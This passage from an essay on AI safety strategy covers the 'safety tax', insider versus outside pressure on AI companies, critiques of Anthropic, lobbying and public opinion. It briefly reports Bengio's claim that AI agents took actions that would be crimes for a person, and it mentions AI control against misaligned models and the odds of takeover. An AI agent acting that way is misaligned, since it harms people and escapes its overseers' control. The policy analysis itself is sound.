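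2. **Careful companies move more slowly.** This depends on the safety tax. A safeguard that slows a company by 20% costs it 2.4 months over a year, which is more than the typical gap between leaders. One that slows it by 1% costs less than four days. So far, caution hasn't kept Anthropic from the frontier or from investors' money.
3. **Reckless companies are more dangerous.** This is true of two companies with equally capable models. But a careful company with a very strong model may be more dangerous than a careless one with a weak model, and some of the worst known incidents of 2026 involved OpenAI and Anthropic, whose safety policies are stricter than most.
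4. **Without rules, careful companies adopt more safeguards than reckless ones.** SaferAI's ratings support this, since the best company scored almost twice the median. However, research can also make a safeguard so cheap that even a careless company uses it.

The argument therefore applies mainly to expensive safeguards. It also assumes that a careful company will keep these safeguards even as it falls behind its rivals. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause before rivals had forced the choice, so a company may well drop a safeguard before it loses its lead. That is a good reason for rules that require companies to act on research findings even when doing so is expensive, but not for doing less research.

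### Telling companies no, and leaving them

MIRI thinks governments should stop seeking the companies' agreement. According to the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a plan is probably wrong if it needs OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to say yes. Investors might replace Altman if he tried to close OpenAI, and another company would carry on the work if he succeeded. MIRI advises policymakers to consult experts on chips, data centres and foreign compliance, and to give the heads of AI companies no influence.

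The objection to a company veto seems right, because a rule that needs the consent of the companies it restrains will be weak. But regulators need to know how the companies train and test their models, and the companies hold most of that information. A legislature can require their executives to testify without letting the companies negotiate the law.

Yoshua Bengio wants safety-minded employees to leave frontier AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) addresses the researchers he trained and those who trained on his work. He admits that he used to believe what he needed to believe to keep doing research he loved, and that he treated catastrophic risk as a remote problem that others would fix. A month earlier, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic left the industry. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports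 that the researcher accused both companies of playing with people's lives by racing to build self-improving models.

Bengio's warning about self-deception applies especially to well-paid people whose shares rise when their employer moves faster. But if only the cautious employees leave, the least cautious will run the tests. Resignations probably help most when they're public and when the people who remain can credibly threaten to follow.

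### What a few insiders can do

The case for staying rests on safeguards that sacrifice little usefulness. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Buck Shlegeris describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Suppose it accepts a 5% slowdown, and researchers offer ten measures that each slow it by 1%. It adopts five. It could adopt all ten if research halved the slowdown from each measure, or if employees persuaded the company to accept a 10% slowdown.

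The model fits what Shlegeris calls a "rushed reasonable developer", which shares the researchers' concerns but has, say, a dangerous competitor a year behind. Such a company wants the most safety it can get for each day of delay, so it will adopt a better method without a law requiring it. It may also spend more on safety when its position is stronger, because a little extra speed is then worth less to it. That is a reason to help careful companies with their capabilities too, though Shlegeris notes that advances soon leak to competitors.

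The model can also apply to a company that cares much less about these risks, as long as insiders have some bargaining power. Valuable employees can threaten to quit and choose which concessions to ask for. They can also see whether the company keeps its promises, which outsiders usually can't.

Outside pressure is clumsier. A company that wants to calm worried staff will do whatever calms them with the least effort, which may do little for safety. Outside assessors have to focus on risks that will convince an audience. Legislators have to specify checkable safeguards in advance, then defend them against lobbyists. Shlegeris therefore advises campaigners to ask for specific actions and to consider how easily outsiders can verify them. AI control, which aims to keep even a misaligned model from doing serious damage, is attractive partly because outsiders can test it more reliably than they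 can test whether a model is aligned.

Insiders have clearly limited influence. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 showed how quickly a company can remove them, whatever the true reason for the dismissals. Even methods that require little from companies spread slowly. More than a year after Anthropic published its classifiers for blocking dangerous requests, nobody had made a ready-to-use library for smaller companies, so their small safety teams had to rebuild the method themselves. Shlegeris has become less enthusiastic about relying on a few insiders using such methods, and now puts more weight on pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices.

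Still, inside work and political work can help each other. A safeguard that one company already uses is much easier to require of the others, because legislators can see that it works and rivals can't plausibly call it impossible. Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that Congress can quietly pass a measure with support from both parties if it costs little, but that an expensive measure tempts one side to start a partisan fight. Research that lowers the safety tax therefore makes a law easier to pass.

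### Backing a careful leader

The 2024 plan combined inside influence with a bet on one company. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, an older statement of the idea, lists four ways to reduce risk: alignment research, standards and monitoring, information security, and "successful-but-careful AI projects", which it calls highly controversial. A careful company at the frontier can try safeguards on the strongest models, show competitors that they work, and get officials to listen.

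Anthropic has done some of this, most clearly with its safety framework. Access to its models also matters for research. A commenter on *Have we already lost?* points out that most of the interesting or worrying behaviours don't appear in small models, so researchers without a frontier model are at a serious disadvantage.

The bet has also concentrated the field at one company. By the same article's estimate, Anthropic employed more of the available safety talent than any other organisation in 2024, and more than half of it by 2026, after adjusting for skill. If the company is wrong about a central question, or if money and status distort its judgement, most of the people best able to notice will work there. Commenters called this exaggerated. One thought it plausible for technical research but false for governance and public opinion, which seems a fair correction.

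In November 2026, critics of Anthropic published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, of weakening its safety pledges and of lobbying for self-serving rules. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety led the effort. In the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. The signatories include Nobel laureates, the head of MIRI and, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the accelerationist known as Beff Jezos.

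Much of the charge is accurate. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, and its draft federal bill would have protected it from strict standards. But the statement's claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is unfair, since the company announced the new policy and published its reasons. The range of signatories makes the statement harder to dismiss as one faction's complaint. But they probably agree on very little else, since people who want a halt and people who want to go faster can both object to a company that calls itself safe.

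The statement had no obvious effect on investors. Anthropic went public the next day, 19 November, and raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A campaign against one company's reputation may also help competitors that make fewer safety promises, unless it leads to rules for all of them. Anthropic's supporters have a similar problem, because the company's influence has been most useful where it made such rules easier to adopt. Relying on that influence instead of rules will be riskier once the company has to answer to shareholders.

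### Rules that come too early and campaigns that backfire

The policy analyst Dean Ball takes the prospect of superintelligence fairly seriously but fears that a rush to act will lock in the wrong rules. He also considers the US government so incompetent and self-serving that light regulation is safer. The unexplained recall of two Anthropic models in June 2026 gives some support to his view of the government. CeSIA's head thinks the disagreement is mainly about how large the danger is. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 50% will accept far more bad regulation to avoid it than someone who thinks it very unlikely. This difference probably explains most of the dispute, though people on both sides could accept a law that expires unless legislators renew it.

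Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, warns that if campaigners frighten powerful people without telling them what to do, those people may decide to build advanced AI first. OpenAI is the standard example, since its founders started it partly out of fear of what others might do with the technology. Campaigners now have specific bills and treaty drafts to offer, which answers much of this worry. Ngo's warning applies better to *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says who is to blame without proposing a rule.

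Leicht expected a different kind of backlash. In 2025, he argued that early campaigners had succeeded because politicians knew they were ignorant about AI and welcomed neutral experts. By then, many politicians thought they understood the subject, and they could quickly look up which side an expert had taken on California's SB 1047. He warned against renaming safety as "security" without changing the policies, and against "poisoned wins" such as minor state laws that would give opponents examples of foolish regulation.

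His advice to avoid state-level fights now looks too cautious. The state laws have since provoked an executive order against them, as he might have predicted. But they also produced the first public evidence that developers were neglecting their own rules, and gave campaigners something to trade for federal standards.

### How the campaign is going

Campaigners have better access than they did in 2025. Bengio told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that AI agents had taken actions that would be crimes if a person committed them (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). A week later Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that the leading companies use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and that cutting this to about 10% would slow the race considerably. In October more than 400 scientists called for an international regulator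 and for companies to disclose AI breaches, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026).

Direct lobbying has had some success too. The campaign group ControlAI had one person, Samuel Buteau, lobbying the Canadian Parliament. He assembled a cross-party group of members who publicly signed a statement on superintelligence, and the effort led to parliamentary hearings, though hearings are still a long way from a law. When G7 ministers discussed AI in 2026, their main concern was child safety. Their declaration mentioned cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction but not loss of control.

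Opponents of AI regulation have more money for elections than its supporters. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025. Meta set aside roughly $65 million for state races. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and hoped to raise at least $50 million. Leading the Future and Meta together had almost four times that amount. Anthropic's gift also made the campaign for rules partly dependent on a company that the rules would bind.

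Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Its early advertisements attacked him over his former job at the data company Palantir, presumably because its strategists thought voters would care more about that than about AI safety.

Polls suggest they were right that few voters saw AI as a priority, at least in 2025. When Gallup asked people to name the country's most important problem, only about 1% mentioned AI, though many were worried about it. The share of Americans telling the pollster YouGov that AI would harm society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and 43% were concerned that it could cause human extinction. AI has become a more prominent concern since then, but politicians can still ignore it more safely than inflation or crime.

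Campaigners disagree about how to change this. A 2025 study by the research group Seismic found that people may start to worry about AI because of issues they already care about, such as jobs and mental health, and that a campaign could begin with those issues and raise catastrophic risk later. Leicht warned against alliances built on these issues, because the safety movement would get the blame for every unpopular rule its partners wanted. A broad coalition could also win laws on chatbots and layoffs that don't affect frontier training, so safety groups that join one would need to decide in advance which demands they won't give up.
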